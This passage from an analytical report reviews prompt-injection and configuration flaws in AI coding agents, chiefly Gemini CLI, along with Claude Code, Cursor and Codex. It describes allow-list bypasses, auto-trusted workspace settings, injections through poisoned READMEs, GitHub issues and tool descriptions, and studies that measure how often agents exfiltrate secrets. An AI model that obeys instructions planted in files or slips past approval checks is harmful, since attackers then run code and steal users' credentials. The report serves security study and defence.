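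Later findings also make it hard to treat the comparison as a lasting ranking. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project's configuration run commands and steal Anthropic access keys when a user opened the project. A flaw in Cursor, another AI coding tool, was closer to Tracebit's scenario. The Hacker News reported that if a user downloaded a project and asked Cursor to "explain the codebase", the agent would follow a context file that led it to trigger the attacker's code.

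### Gemini CLI after the patch

On 13 August 2025, less than three weeks after Google released version 0.1.14, a researcher known as xplo1t-sec reported another fault in Gemini CLI, which could still split a line into commands differently from the shell. Through this fault, an attacker could use a file in a downloaded project to run a command that the user had explicitly banned, and the confirmation prompt did not list that command separately.

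Google rejected the report on 5 September, arguing that users choose to run files of this kind and should review them before installing them. Its comment to Tracebit about sandboxing had likewise left users responsible for protecting themselves. The researcher appealed the next day, pointing out that the files often arrive inside a project and that the prompt was misleading. Google accepted the report on 7 October and paid a bounty.

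By December 2025, Gemini CLI handled ordinary command chaining properly. Mint Security's *Agent sandboxes can break* confirms that when a user had allowed one harmless command in the settings, the program would not automatically run a longer line with other commands attached. This is independent evidence that Google had dealt with the weakness Cox exploited. However, Mint also found that a single command, written in an unusual way, could open a connection to an attacker's machine under an approval meant for something harmless. Mint reported this on 12 December, and Google paid a bounty and fixed it in January 2026.

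The most serious advisory came in April 2026, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. It covered two faults in headless use, when Gemini CLI runs without a user present, for example in an automated job that reviews code submitted to a GitHub project. Only one of the faults involved prompt injection. Google fixed both in version 0.39.1.

The workspace-trust fault let an attacker run code on the machine without persuading the model of anything. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, according to a copy of the advisory from Miggo, a security company. An attacker therefore only had to put malicious settings in that folder. A sandbox would not have helped, because the code ran before the sandbox had started, according to a report quoted by The Hacker News from Novee Security, whose researcher was one of two that Google credited.

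The allow-list fault had more in common with Cox's finding. Someone setting up an automated job could permit a few safe commands, but with `--yolo` switched on the program ignored which commands were listed, so an entry that permitted only `echo`, which prints text, permitted every shell command. An attacker still had to get the model to request a harmful command, and could do so with text in a public GitHub issue. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes combining such an issue with a leaked credentials file to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

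The two faults show that matching commands against a list was still a weak point nine months after the first patch. Neither would have affected the user in Cox's video, who was answering prompts at a terminal.

Google registered the April flaw as CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). Another CVE number followed on 10 September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) rates that flaw's severity at 9.2 and describes another attack through a settings file in an untrusted folder. The entry links to the April advisory and to the release with the April fix, so it probably records a related flaw that Google had already fixed.

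### Approvals and users in 2026

Gemini CLI still asks the user before running a shell command that no rule or earlier approval covers. Google still documents the check introduced in commit #2653, which compares each part of a chained command with the permitted commands in the user's settings. A rule can also cover only some of a program's commands, so a user can allow `git status` without allowing everything `git` can do.

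Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* show that since version 0.20.0 (1 December 2025), users can save an "Always Allow" decision beyond the current session. A hasty approval can therefore do harm for longer, although a narrow approval permits less. Version 0.24.0, released in January 2026, made folders untrusted by default, and version 0.41.0 in May added stricter checks on shell commands.

Google still develops Gemini CLI, but mostly for business customers. It released version 0.54.0 on 6 August 2026, after moving individual users to a successor, Antigravity CLI. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Gemini CLI would stop working on 18 June for free users and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra. Companies with the relevant licences and anyone with a paid access key kept it, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini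 CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Many of Cox's potential victims would have tried Gemini CLI on a free account in its first month, and those developers would now be using a different program.

### Controlled tests on other attacks

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested Gemini CLI 0.9.0, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside six other products in November 2025. A coding agent reads the descriptions of add-on tools to learn what each tool does, and they put their malicious instructions in those descriptions rather than in a project's files. The four attacks tried to read sensitive files, secretly record the user's activity, create deceptive links, and download and run a script.

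The researchers graded each result as safe, partial or unsafe. Gemini CLI and Claude Code got identical grades: partial for the attack on sensitive files and safe for the other three. One of those safe grades didn't depend on the model resisting the attack, because the researchers judged that a terminal could not produce the deceptive link. Cursor was unsafe against all four attacks.

The grades are too coarse to establish that Gemini CLI had caught up with Claude Code since Tracebit's comparison. Huang and colleagues report no success rates, so two products with the same grade could have failed at quite different frequencies, and neither was tested with a poisoned README. Their survey of earlier flaws should not count as confirming Cox's finding either, because it wrongly describes the Gemini CLI attack as working through poisoned tools.

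A larger experiment from August 2026 used poisoned projects and measured how often the attacks worked. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 20 real projects from GitHub and planted code that would send a secret to a server they controlled. They then gave a coding agent an ordinary job. They varied the job, the wording of the request and any extra guidance given to the agent, which produced 48 combinations. They tried each one on all 20 projects with two versions of the malicious code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The main experiment used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

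| Job given to the agent | Runs in which the secret reached the server | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the agent was asked to run tests as when it was asked to fix a bug. A single demonstration could not have revealed this difference, because it involves one project and one request. Running tests was also riskier than building the project, even though a further analysis found that the agent read the poisoned file less often when running tests (72% of runs, against 86% when building). Once the agent had read the file, the attack succeeded in 51% of test runs and 26% of builds. Zhu and colleagues think the agent treated build files as something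 to inspect and test files as something to execute.

Adding security rules to the agent's guidance made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce the number of thefts. The warning often came too late to stop the code.

The researchers ran smaller comparisons with other agents and models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant, which fits Tracebit's favourable view of Claude. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable in OpenCode, an open-source agent, so the program seems to matter as well as the model. The Codex results do not contradict Tracebit's, because the experiment let the agents do anything without asking, which removed the confirmation prompt and allow-list that Cox's attack had to defeat.

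Zhu and colleagues also planted a different kind of malicious material, code that did its damage when the agent ran it, whereas Cox's README contained instructions that the model had to read and follow. None of the four jobs resembled "Tell me about this repo", and none of the agents was Gemini CLI. An agent that only has to describe a project has little need to build it or run its tests, so planted code might well do nothing. Cox's instructions could take effect as soon as Gemini opened the README. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often Cox's attack would have worked.

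The results on wording come closer to Tracebit's scenario, since "Tell me about this repo" is a very short request. Very terse requests lowered the success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned files. In another, they compare two runs on the same project, in which the agent given the terse request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and so never reached the malicious test. The second explanation is more convincing because it rests on recorded behaviour, though only from one pair of runs. Doing less would still offer a Gemini CLI user little protection, because a README is one of the first files an agent is likely to open.
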